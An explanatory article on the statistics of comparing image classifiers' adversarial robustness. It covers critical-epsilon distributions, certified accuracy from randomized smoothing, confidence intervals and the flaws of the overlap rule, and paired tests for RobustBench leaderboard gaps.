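# Comparing the adversarial robustness of neural networks from a sample of inputs

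## Measuring a network's robustness on a sample of inputs

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep giving the correct answer when someone makes small, hostile changes to its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which take in the brightness values of an image's pixels and return a label such as "cat" or "7". An attacker can often make such a network return a wrong label by altering the pixels so slightly that the image looks unchanged to a person. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers compare how well networks withstand these perturbations, for instance to choose a network for a safety-critical task or to find out whether a new training method helps. They can test only a finite number of images, so their scores are estimates, and a ranking based on them can be wrong.

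### Perturbations, attacks and verifiers

Any claim about robustness needs a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. This limit, the perturbation size ε, is meaningful only together with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The l∞ norm takes the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 8/255 lets an attacker shift every pixel by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. The l2 norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l0 norm counts the changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. Because the norms measure different things, values of ε under different norms can't be compared directly to tell which limit is stricter. For example, *FocusBranch* (2026), which presents a method for the l0 norm, uses ε between 3 and 6, whereas Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*,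 use values near 0.007 under l∞ for images of handwritten digits.

An instance is a single input, such as an image, used to test a network. A researcher can use an attack or a verifier to find out whether the network withstands every perturbation of size ε to that instance.

An attack searches for a perturbation that makes the network misclassify an instance. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. If the attack succeeds, the network is not robust on that instance. If it fails, the network may still not be robust there, because a better attack might succeed. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, attacks therefore give only an upper bound on the share of instances on which a network is robust,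 and a badly tuned attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

A verifier tries to prove that no successful perturbation exists. There are infinitely many candidates, so it analyzes the network's arithmetic instead of testing them one by one. A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The verifier computes a lower bound on the gap between the correct label's score and those of its rivals, and if that bound is above zero, the network is robust on the instance. Incomplete verifiers save time by working on a simplified version of the problem. Their proofs still hold, as *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) points out, but a bound below zero may only mean that the simplification was too crude. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) reports that one such method, α-CROWN, gave extremely loose bounds under l2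 perturbations, especially for large networks. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Sidibomma, 2026) defines complete verifiers as those that always return a definite yes or no given sufficient time, though in practice they run out of time on some instances.

### Five measures and how they can disagree

Running a verifier at several perturbation sizes helps locate the limit of a network's robustness on one instance. If the network is robust at 0.01 and an adversarial example exists at 0.02, the limit lies between the two, and further queries narrow it down, though each may take a lot of computation. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) base their analysis in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* on this limit, which they call the critical ε. It is the largest perturbation size at which no perturbation can change the network's correct answer on the instance. An instance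 that the network gets wrong before any perturbation has no critical ε. The critical ε values of many instances together make up the network's robustness distribution.

The usual scores summarize that distribution. Robust accuracy is the share of instances that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation of a fixed size. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof or a high-confidence certificate supports this. The average critical ε is the mean of the distribution. The robustness margin, which Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues introduced in *Robustness Margin*, is a low quantile, for example the critical ε that 95% of instances reach or exceed.

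The following table uses invented values for ten images that both networks classify correctly. The norm is l∞, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Image | Critical ε, network A | Critical ε, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| 9 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
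| 10 | 0.037 | 0.061 |

Robust accuracy at ε = 0.02 is the share of values that are at least 0.02, which is ten out of ten for A and seven out of ten for B. Sorting each column gives the margin, which is the largest value that the required share of images reaches. With ten images, 90% is a more sensible share than 95%. Nine of A's ten values reach 0.022, so its margin is 0.022.

| Measure (own calculation) | Network A | Network B | Better network |
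|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.02 | 100% | 70% | A |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 | 40% | 60% | B |
| Average critical ε | 0.0285 | 0.0360 | B |
| Robustness margin (90% of images) | 0.022 | 0.009 | A |

If a complete verifier had settled every query, certified accuracy would equal robust accuracy here. The other measures disagree because the two distributions have different shapes. Network A's values lie close together, while B is very robust on some images and very fragile on others. Bosman and colleagues object to robust accuracy because ε has to be fixed in advance, and the score then does not show how much more perturbation an image could have withstood. Kielhöfer and colleagues prefer the margin because it starts from a tolerable failure rate, which engineers are used to setting. That is a fair point, but the choice of rate can also change a ranking, and the margin depends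 on the most fragile images, of which a small sample contains few. A random sample of ten images has a 60% chance of containing none from the most fragile 5% (own calculation).

Reports of robust accuracy also need to state the denominator. Suppose the sample originally had twelve images, and two were removed because both networks misclassified them. Network A's robust accuracy at ε = 0.02 is then 100% of the correctly classified images but 83% of all images. Bosman and colleagues note that both conventions are in use. Counting only correctly classified images can overstate the robustness of a network that misclassifies the hard images, since those images are excluded from its test.

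### Standard error, confidence intervals and coverage

The ten images matter only as a guide to untested images. Statisticians call the full collection of interest the population and the tested part the sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this idea to language models by treating test questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite population of possible questions. The same reasoning works for images.

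A different sample would have given a different score. The standard error says how large such differences typically are. It is easy to confuse with the spread, which is the standard deviation of the per-instance values (on a log scale where critical ε is roughly log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve). Spread describes how much single images differ from one another; the standard error describes how precisely the sample average estimates the population average. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the relation for an average:

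standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the values and n is the number of instances.

The square root arises because fragile and sturdy images partly offset each other in a sum over n independently drawn images, so the sum's typical distance from its expected value grows only in proportion to √n. Dividing by n to get the average leaves an error proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many images. For robust accuracy, where each image counts as 0 or 1, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share of 1s. At p = 60%, it is 4.9 percentage points with 100 images, 2.4 with 400 and 0.5 with 10,000 (own calculation).

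A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range around the estimate. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, but for an average over only ten images the multiplier should be 2.26. In the invented example, this gives an average critical ε of 0.025 to 0.032 for network A and 0.020 to 0.052 for network B, whose values vary more (own calculation). Some studies call one network more robust only when the two intervals do not overlap, but this convention has problems.

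The 95% describes the method. If researchers drew many fresh samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population value, provided that the method works as intended. The share that actually contains it is the method's coverage. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked coverage by simulating 80,000 sets of right and wrong answers, each with 3 to 100 questions and a known true score. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

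The formula is even less reliable for scores near 0% or 100%. Network A was robust on all ten images at ε = 0.02, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which is far too narrow for a sample of ten images. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 72% to 100% here (own calculation).

### Which instances, how well measured, which trained copy

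These formulas deal with one source of error, the choice of instances, and they assume that the choice was random, which it often is not. Le and Cao, for example, verified the first 100 images of each test set, which is unbiased only if the order of the images is unrelated to their difficulty. The mix of classes also matters. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between the robustness distributions of different digits in most of the cases they examined, so a sample with too many of the more robust digits raises the score, and the confidence interval does not account for this error.

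Error in measuring each instance behaves differently. Miller writes the variance of an average score as

(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

where Var(x) is the variance between questions and E[σ²] is the average noise in a model's answers to any one question. A larger n shrinks both parts. That suits a language model that answers at random to some degree, but errors in measuring critical ε tend to lean one way. Bosman and colleagues test a grid of perturbation sizes and record the last one that the verifier proved safe. If the network is robust at 0.003 and fails at 0.005, they enter 0.003, and a time-out between two grid points can push the entry lower still. Weak attacks err in the opposite direction. In neither case does a larger sample remove the bias.

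Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report a case in which measurement error is much larger than sampling error. Two image classifiers were each tested on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, at ε = 2/255 under l∞, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image for the verifier. One network reached a certified accuracy of 66.04% of all images, and the verifier timed out on a further 6.58%. A wider version of the network reached 60.28%, with time-outs on 14.33%. Since the images that timed out may or may not be robust, the robust accuracy on this test set lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one (own calculation). The standard error from sampling is only about half a percentage point. The wider network may therefore be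 the more robust of the two, but longer or better verification would be needed to find out.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 2,637 instances that the verifier NeuralSAT solved and 94 for which its verdict was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such verdict.

The remaining source of error is the training run. Training starts from random weights, so the same architecture (the layout of a network's layers) yields a different network each time. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports that copies with the same test accuracy each had their own vulnerable spots. Le and Cao trained ten copies of a small network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed and stopping each copy once it reached 99.4% test accuracy. On 100 test images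 at ε = 0.007, the copies' certified accuracy averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation between copies of 28.9 percentage points. The standard error from drawing 100 images is about 5 points (own calculation). Luck with the images does not explain the spread between copies, because copies that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50 (correlation 0.986).

The 28.9-point difference between copies is startling, but it depends on the ε at which Le and Cao measured it. Mean certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, roughly 30 points for each 0.001. At that rate, a 28.9-point difference corresponds to a shift of only about 0.001 in critical ε (own calculation). This is consistent with *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), where the distance to the nearest wrong answer varied less between five seeds for one image than between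 images for one seed. Le and Cao also used ordinary training, and networks trained for certification may vary less or more. On their other dataset, photographs of the Martian surface, the standard deviation between copies was mostly 5 to 6 points, not far above the sampling error. At one perturbation size, how well the copies did on one half of the test set correlated only weakly with how well they did on the other (0.311). Some of that variation is probably noise from the small sample, even though all copies were tested on the same images.

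Intervals computed over instances leave out the variation that comes from retraining. Such an interval treats the trained network as fixed and estimates how that network would perform on further images, which is useful to someone about to deploy it. The interval is not enough to show that wider networks, or networks from a new training method, are more robust, since another training run might reverse the order. To support such a claim, researchers have to train several copies of each network and include the variation between copies in the error.

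## Certified accuracy on 500 images and the meaning of overlapping intervals

Verifiers that work through a network's arithmetic scale poorly to large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by running the network on many noisy copies of an image and deriving a guarantee from how often each label comes up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used it to certify classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They tested these classifiers on 500 images, and later papers have often used the same number. With so few images, the confidence intervals for two networks' certified accuracy often overlap, and readers can easily misinterpret the overlap.

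### How noisy copies certify an image

Smoothing builds a new classifier from an ordinary network, called the base classifier. Given an image, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often when random Gaussian noise is added to every pixel. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of that noise and is the same for all images.

Suppose that the base classifier gives the correct label on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and that p is above one half. An attacker who shifts the image by a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and the new cloud largely coincide, so the share of correct labels can't fall far. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. Of all base classifiers with share p, the most fragile is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, and for that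 classifier the share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the l2 size of the perturbation, Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The correct label keeps its majority as long as this expression stays above one half. That holds for every perturbation smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

which is the certified radius. It is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's critical ε for the image, and Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from p alone.

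Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the most frequent label, then 100,000 new copies to count how often that label appears. From the count it computes a lower confidence bound, which exceeds p with a probability α of at most 0.001, and puts the bound into the formula for R. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

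At σ = 0.25, a label that appears on 80,000 of the 100,000 copies gets a radius of 0.21, and one that appears on 99,000 gets 0.57 (own calculation). Even a unanimous count gives only about 0.95, because 100,000 copies can't rule out a tiny share of wrong labels. Certified accuracy therefore drops abruptly to zero beyond this maximum radius, however robust the network really is there.

### How many images, and how large the gaps are

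Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image. At that rate, 500 images take about 15 hours, and 10,000 would take almost 13 days on the same hardware (own calculation). They certified the full CIFAR-10 test set, whose smaller images took 15 seconds each.

The practice has changed little since. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses 500 randomly chosen ImageNet images, 100,000 noisy copies of each, and α = 0.001. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method that needs no noise, says that smoothing requires so much computation that most evaluations of it have used at most 1,000 images.

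The gaps between methods vary widely. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 84.3% on CIFAR-10 for its new method at an l1 radius of 0.5 (the l1 norm adds up the sizes of all pixel changes), compared with 69.8% for the best earlier method. This 14.5-point gap would be clear even if each method were tested on a separate set of 500 images. Of two older methods in the same comparison, one leads by 4.7 points at radius 0.5 and the other by 0.7 points at radius 2.0. With separate sets, even 10,000 images per method would be too few to distinguish a 0.7-point gap from chance (own calculation).

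Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results contain a pair with a typical small gap. At an l2 radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 49%, and the one with σ = 0.50 has 46%. The denominator is all 500 images, so wrong answers and abstentions both count as failures. The usual formula gives these 95% intervals (own calculation):

| Noise level | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | 95% interval |
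|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 49% | 44.6% to 53.4% |
| σ = 0.50 | 46% | 41.6% to 50.4% |

The intervals overlap over most of their length. Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.25 as the best noise level for this radius but report no intervals.

### What the 99.9% refers to

Cohen and colleagues define the 99.9% confidence level of each certificate over the noise draws in their certification procedure. If someone ran the procedure many times on one image with fresh noise, at most about one run in 1,000 would return a radius that is too large. Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that such a failure is an overestimate of p for that image. The confidence level does not account for the choice of images, so it does not measure the reliability of the certified accuracy.

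The noise draws have little effect on the score. With α = 0.001 and 500 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most one half. Cohen and colleagues also derive a correction for the whole test set. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier really classifies correctly and robustly is at least

[Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α)

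where m is the number of images and Y is the number that received a correct label and a sufficient radius. For a score of 49% on 500 images, with α and ρ both at 0.001, the bound is 48.0% (own calculation). Cohen and colleagues considered the difference negligible and reported the uncorrected scores, which is reasonable.

The corrected bound still applies only to those 500 images. The 95% interval for the population of images extends 4.4 points to either side of the score, and narrowing it requires more images. Running a million noisy copies of each image instead of 100,000 would bring the certified radii closer to their theoretical values but would hardly change this interval. Similarly, when testing a language model, repeated attempts on one prompt do not replace additional prompts.

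### Why the overlap rule misses real differences

Consider two networks tested on separate random samples of images, with standard errors s₁ and s₂. Their 95% intervals extend 1.96 s₁ and 1.96 s₂ from the two scores. Under the overlap rule, one network counts as more robust only when the intervals are apart, so the gap between the scores has to exceed

1.96 (s₁ + s₂)

The interval for the difference starts from the error in the gap itself. When two errors are independent, their variances add up, so the standard error of the gap is √(s₁² + s₂²). The interval excludes zero when the gap exceeds

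1.96 √(s₁² + s₂²)

This threshold is always lower than the overlap rule's, because the standard error of the difference is like the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are the two separate standard errors, and the hypotenuse is shorter than those sides added together. The overlap rule in effect allows for one network having a very unlucky sample while the other has a very lucky one, which is rarer than either event alone.

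Suppose that one network has a certified accuracy of 60% and another has 67%, each on its own 500 images (own calculation):

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 60% | 2.19 points | 55.7% to 64.3% |
| Second network | 67% | 2.10 points | 62.9% to 71.1% |
| Difference | 7 points | 3.04 points | 1.0 to 13.0 points |

The two separate intervals overlap between 62.9% and 64.3%, so the overlap rule detects no difference. However, the interval for the difference lies entirely above zero. The corresponding p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction if the networks were equally robust, is about 0.02. With these standard errors, the observed gap must exceed 8.4 points for the separate intervals not to overlap, but only 6.0 points for the interval for the difference to exclude zero. If the true gap were 7 points, the overlap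 rule would detect it in about 32% of new samples, and the interval for the difference would detect it in about 63% (own calculation).

Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, explain that whenever two intervals do not overlap, the standard test also finds a significant difference, but it may still find one when they do overlap. They accept the overlap rule for formal testing only if the analyst knows its deficiencies and lacks the information for a better method. For certified accuracy on separate samples, that information is the two scores and the number of images in each sample, which papers can easily report.

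When the standard errors are equal, s₁ + s₂ is √2 times the standard error of the gap. The overlap rule therefore requires a gap of 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors of the difference, instead of 1.96. Maghsoodloo and Huang (2010), in *Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals*, calculate that it then declares a difference between equally good candidates in only 0.56% of cases, although its user probably has 5% in mind. The rule becomes less strict as the standard errors grow apart, for example because one network was cheap enough to certify on many more images. Their figures also include the confidence level at which separate intervals would have the intended 5% error rate:

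| Larger standard error divided by smaller | Error rate of the overlap rule with 95% intervals | Interval level that restores 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 0.85% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 90.4% |

At similar scores, a ratio of 2 arises when one network has four times as many test images as the other.

The rule's strictness depends on the two standard errors rather than on a deliberate choice, and few readers know how strict it is. A strict test can be useful, particularly when a paper compares many networks and some gaps will look significant by chance. But a researcher who wants an error rate of 0.56% can compute a 99.4% interval for the difference and say so.

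### Intervals meant for comparison

Readers still want to compare networks by looking at a chart. Goldstein and Healy (1995), in *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, addressed this problem for cases such as school performance, where a publication gives estimates for many schools and each reader compares a few. They proposed drawing the confidence intervals so that comparisons by eye have the required error rate on average. The rate holds only on average because pairs with different ratios of standard errors need different confidence levels, and the chart shows only one interval per network.

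For two networks with equal standard errors, the level is about 83%, and each interval extends 1.39 standard errors from the score. In the example above, the intervals become 57.0% to 63.0% and 64.1% to 69.9%, which no longer overlap (own calculation). But each interval now has only about an 83% chance of containing its network's true score. A chart with such intervals needs a clear caption, because most readers will assume a 95% level.

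A rough correction also works for ordinary 95% intervals. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, notes that two intervals can overlap by about half the length of one arm (the distance from the score to the end of its interval) before the p-value rises to 0.05. The intervals for 60% and 67% have arms of about 4.2 points and overlap by 1.4 points, which is less than half an arm, so by this rule the p-value is below 0.05.

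This reasoning does not work when both scores come from the same images. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) compares four ways of calculating certificates for one network, using the same noise draws on all 2,021 images of CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. At a radius of 0.3, one calculation gives a score of 52.70%, while the other three give 34.49%, 34.59% and 34.14%. The 95% intervals for these three scores each extend about two points to either side (own calculation), so they overlap almost completely. But an unusually hard set of images would have lowered all three scores together, so the overlap is very little evidence of which of the three calculations certifies more.

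Even researchers often get this wrong. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), 473 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals adjusted a figure until two averages looked just significantly different. The results suggest that many had severe misconceptions about error bars, and that many did not appreciate that it matters whether the two averages are independent or come from repeated measurements.

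### Overlap as evidence of equality

The two ImageNet classifiers scored 49% (σ = 0.25) and 46% (σ = 0.50). If we treat the samples as separate, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.2 to 9.2 points (own calculation). The scores therefore do not support the ranking, because on the population of images the classifier with σ = 0.50 could be about three points better, or the one with σ = 0.25 about nine points better. Cohen and colleagues probably certified the same 500 images at both noise levels. If so, a paired comparison could give a narrower interval, but it would require more data than the two percentages.

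The sample leaves open which noise level is best at radius 0.5, but it gives much better support for the wider pattern in their results, that more noise lowers accuracy at small radii. At radius 0, which only requires a correct answer, the scores are 67% for σ = 0.25 and 57% for σ = 0.50, and the interval for the difference runs from 4.0 to 16.0 points (own calculation).

Concluding that the two classifiers are equally robust at that radius would be just as wrong, since they differ by nine points. Colegrave and Ruxton (2003), in *Confidence intervals are a more useful complement to nonsignificant tests*, recommend looking at the confidence interval after a non-significant result instead of calculating the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a difference of some assumed size. The interval shows directly which differences remain plausible.

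A claim of equivalence needs a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The researcher should set the margin before seeing the scores, since a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to support the claim. The claim is supported if the interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. Statisticians commonly use a 90% interval because it corresponds to two tests at the 5% level, one to exclude the possibility that the first network is better by more than the margin and one to exclude the possibility that the second is.

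The 90% interval for the difference between the two ImageNet classifiers runs from −2.2 to 8.2 points, so the data do not show that they are within five points of each other. At scores near 50%, 500 separate images per network are too few to show this, because the 90% interval would extend 5.2 points to either side even if both networks had exactly the same score. To have an 80% chance of showing that two equally robust networks are within three points of each other, a researcher would need about 4,800 separate images for each (own calculation). Showing that two networks are equivalent often takes more images than showing that one is better, and a non-significant difference on 500 images is far from sufficient evidence of equivalence.

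### Scores near 0% and 100%

All these calculations use the usual interval based on the standard error, known as the normal or Wald interval. It works well enough for 500 images and scores near 50%, but certified accuracy approaches zero at large radii and, on easy datasets, 100% at small radii.

The formula estimates the standard error from the observed score, which causes problems when that score is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose that a network is robust on 99.8% of all images. In 37% of samples of 500 images, it will be robust on every one (own calculation). The interval then shrinks to the single value of 100%, as it did for the ten invented images, so a nominal 95% interval misses the true score more than a third of the time. One success in 500 gives an interval from −0.2% to 0.6%, although a score cannot be negative.

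The Wilson interval asks which true scores are compatible with the observed one, and for each candidate it uses the standard error that this candidate would imply. A true score of 99.5% implies some variation between samples, so the interval keeps a sensible width even when the observed score is 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval asks the same question with exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. The table compares the three at a level of 95% for 500 images (own calculation):

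| Certified images | Score | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 0.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.1% to 1.9% | 0.4% to 2.3% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| 245 | 49% | 44.6% to 53.4% | 44.6% to 53.4% | 44.5% to 53.5% |
| 491 | 98.2% | 97.0% to 99.4% | 96.6% to 99.1% | 96.6% to 99.2% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 99.2% to 100% | 99.3% to 100% |

Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least the stated coverage and usually exceeds it. Cohen and colleagues use a one-sided version to bound p. Caution makes sense there because an overestimate would produce a false certificate. But Voráček shows that with 100 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the interval always contains every value of p above roughly 0.93, so the procedure can never certify the larger radii that such values would justify. He proposes a randomized version whose coverage is exactly the stated level.

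For a score over images, coverage close to 95% is usually more useful than a guarantee of at least 95%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the normal interval's coverage is erratic far more often than people assume, and that the textbook rules for when to use it are unreliable. They recommend the Wilson interval, or the similar Jeffreys interval, for small samples. For larger ones they suggest the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two successes and two failures to the data before applying the normal formula. Their follow-up, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002), shows that the Wilson interval is also shorter on average than the normal one, except near 0% and 100%, where the normal interval is too short to give 95% coverage.

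Scores close to 100% also leave little room for gaps between networks. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists certified accuracies on MNIST of 97.0% for the training method MACER and 98.2% for another, SmoothMix, both at an l2 radius of 0.5. The 1.2-point gap equals six images out of 500 or 120 out of 10,000. The interval for the difference would run from −0.7 to 3.1 points with 500 separate images for each method, and from 0.8 to 1.6 points with 10,000 (own calculation).

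## Small gaps between many networks on the RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues started it because many published defences had turned out to be much weaker against better attacks than their papers claimed. The leaderboard uses far more than the 500 images common in randomized smoothing, but it also compares about a hundred networks, and neighbouring entries are often less than half a percentage point apart.

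### How RobustBench scores a network

The main leaderboard uses CIFAR-10 images, allows perturbations of up to 8/255 under l∞, and computes robust accuracy over all test images. RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and applies each one only to the images that withstood the earlier ones. The first two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, while the others also use its gradients, which show how each pixel affects the error.

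Some network designs stop these attacks without being more robust, so Croce and colleagues restrict which networks can be entered. A network's gradients must generally be nonzero, since a zero gradient gives an attack no direction to follow. The network must not classify using randomness, which excludes smoothed classifiers, and it must not run an optimization procedure for each image. Researchers must also have a public paper about the network and share its trained weights, so that the maintainers can run the evaluation themselves.

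Even within these rules, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. It reduced one network's claimed robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.5%, but when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of once, the score fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers a score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, because an attack with less information should not do better. The maintainers then run further attacks, and outsiders can submit their own. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest score from any of these evaluations, which it calls the best known robust accuracy.

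As of April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 robust networks for this setting, the newest from 2024. These were the top ten (the gaps are own calculations):

| Rank | Network | Year | AutoAttack | Best known | Gap to next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 73.71% | 73.71% | 0.61 |
| 2 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 1.51 |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 2024 | 71.59% | 71.59% | 0.52 |
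| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 71.07% | 71.07% | 0.38 |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 70.69% | 70.69% | 0.98 |
| 6 | MixedNUTS (two networks combined) | 2024 | 70.08% | 69.71% | 0.77 |
| 7 | MeanSparse RaWideResNet-70-16 | 2024 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 0.88 |
| 8 | ResNet-152 and WideResNet-70-16 combined | 2024 | 68.06% | 68.06% | 0.33 |
| 9 | WideResNet-28-10 | 2024 | 67.73% | 67.73% | 0.42 |
| 10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 2023 | 67.31% | 67.31% | 0.75 |

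The leaderboard does not list the number of images, but its two-decimal scores are consistent with using the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. If so, each image changes a score by 0.01 percentage points. Among the top 20 entries, the median gap between neighbours is 0.46 points, or 46 images, and the networks in 16th and 17th place have the same score (own calculation).

With 10,000 images and a robust accuracy of 70%, the standard error of one score is 0.46 percentage points. If each network had its own random sample of images, the gap between two networks would have to exceed 1.27 points for the 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero, and 1.8 points for their separate 95% intervals not to overlap. By the 1.27-point standard, only one of the 19 pairs of neighbours in the top 20 could be told apart, the networks in second and third place (own calculation).

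### Comparing two networks image by image

That standard is too strict, because all entries are tested on the same images. A hard test set lowers all their scores, so the gap between two networks varies less than it would if each were tested on different images.

To see by how much, give each image a value of 1 for network A if A withstands the attacks on it and 0 if A fails, and do the same for network B. The gap between the two scores is the average of A's value minus B's value, and its variance is

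(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

where Cov(A, B) is the covariance of the two values. It is positive if the networks tend to fail on the same images. With separate samples there is no covariance term, which gives the formula for independent errors. With shared images, the more the failures coincide, the more the last term takes away.

For values of 0 and 1, the variance depends only on a few counts. Let f_A be the number of images on which only A fails and f_B the number on which only B fails. On all other images, the networks both fail or both succeed, so the difference there is zero. The gap is (f_B − f_A)/n, and its standard error is

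√(f_A + f_B − (f_B − f_A)²/n) / n

The squared term is negligible when the gap is small. If the networks were equally robust, each image on which they disagree would be as likely to count against A as against B, like a coin toss. McNemar's test checks whether the disagreements are more one-sided than coin tosses would usually be:

z = (f_B − f_A) / √(f_A + f_B)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With only a few disagreements, a researcher can use exact binomial probabilities instead of this approximation. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes the same kind of test for comparing two parties in an opinion poll, using only the respondents who chose one of the two.

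Suppose that A has a robust accuracy of 70.4% and B has 70.0%, a gap of 40 images. The scores alone do not determine z (own calculation):

| | Unrelated failures | Similar failures | Nearly identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B fails | 2,112 images | 420 images | 120 images |
| Only A fails | 2,072 images | 380 images | 80 images |
| Correlation of results | 0 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.65 points | 0.28 points | 0.14 points |
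| 95% interval for the gap | −0.87 to 1.67 | −0.15 to 0.95 | 0.12 to 0.68 |
| z | 0.62 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

The first column gives the same result as separate samples would. In the second, the interval is less than half as wide, but A's lead of 0.4 points could still be luck. In the third, the same lead is significant (p = 0.005).

The formula can also be solved for the number of images on which two networks can disagree before a given lead stops being significant. The leader is 61 images ahead of second place, which is significant if the two disagree on fewer than about 970 images. Fourth place is 38 images ahead of fifth, and the limit there is about 375 (own calculation). The second-placed network is the leading network with an extra operator added after training, so the two probably fail on mostly the same images. The networks in fourth and fifth place have different architectures and may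 well disagree more often.

RobustBench's leaderboard lists only total scores, so readers cannot run McNemar's test on it, but for many entries they can generate the results for each input themselves. Croce and colleagues offer trained networks for download in the Model Zoo, which had more than 80 when their paper appeared, and RobustBench supplies the code to load and test them. Submitters do not have to make their weights public, however, so readers may not be able to test some pairs. Both networks should also be tested with the same software. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which presents a newer attack, reports that its scores differ slightly from RobustBench's because it used newer versions of the Python libraries. In May 2022, RobustBench corrected how it resized images on its leaderboard for ordinary image corruptions such as noise and blur, and the top two ImageNet entries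 swapped places.

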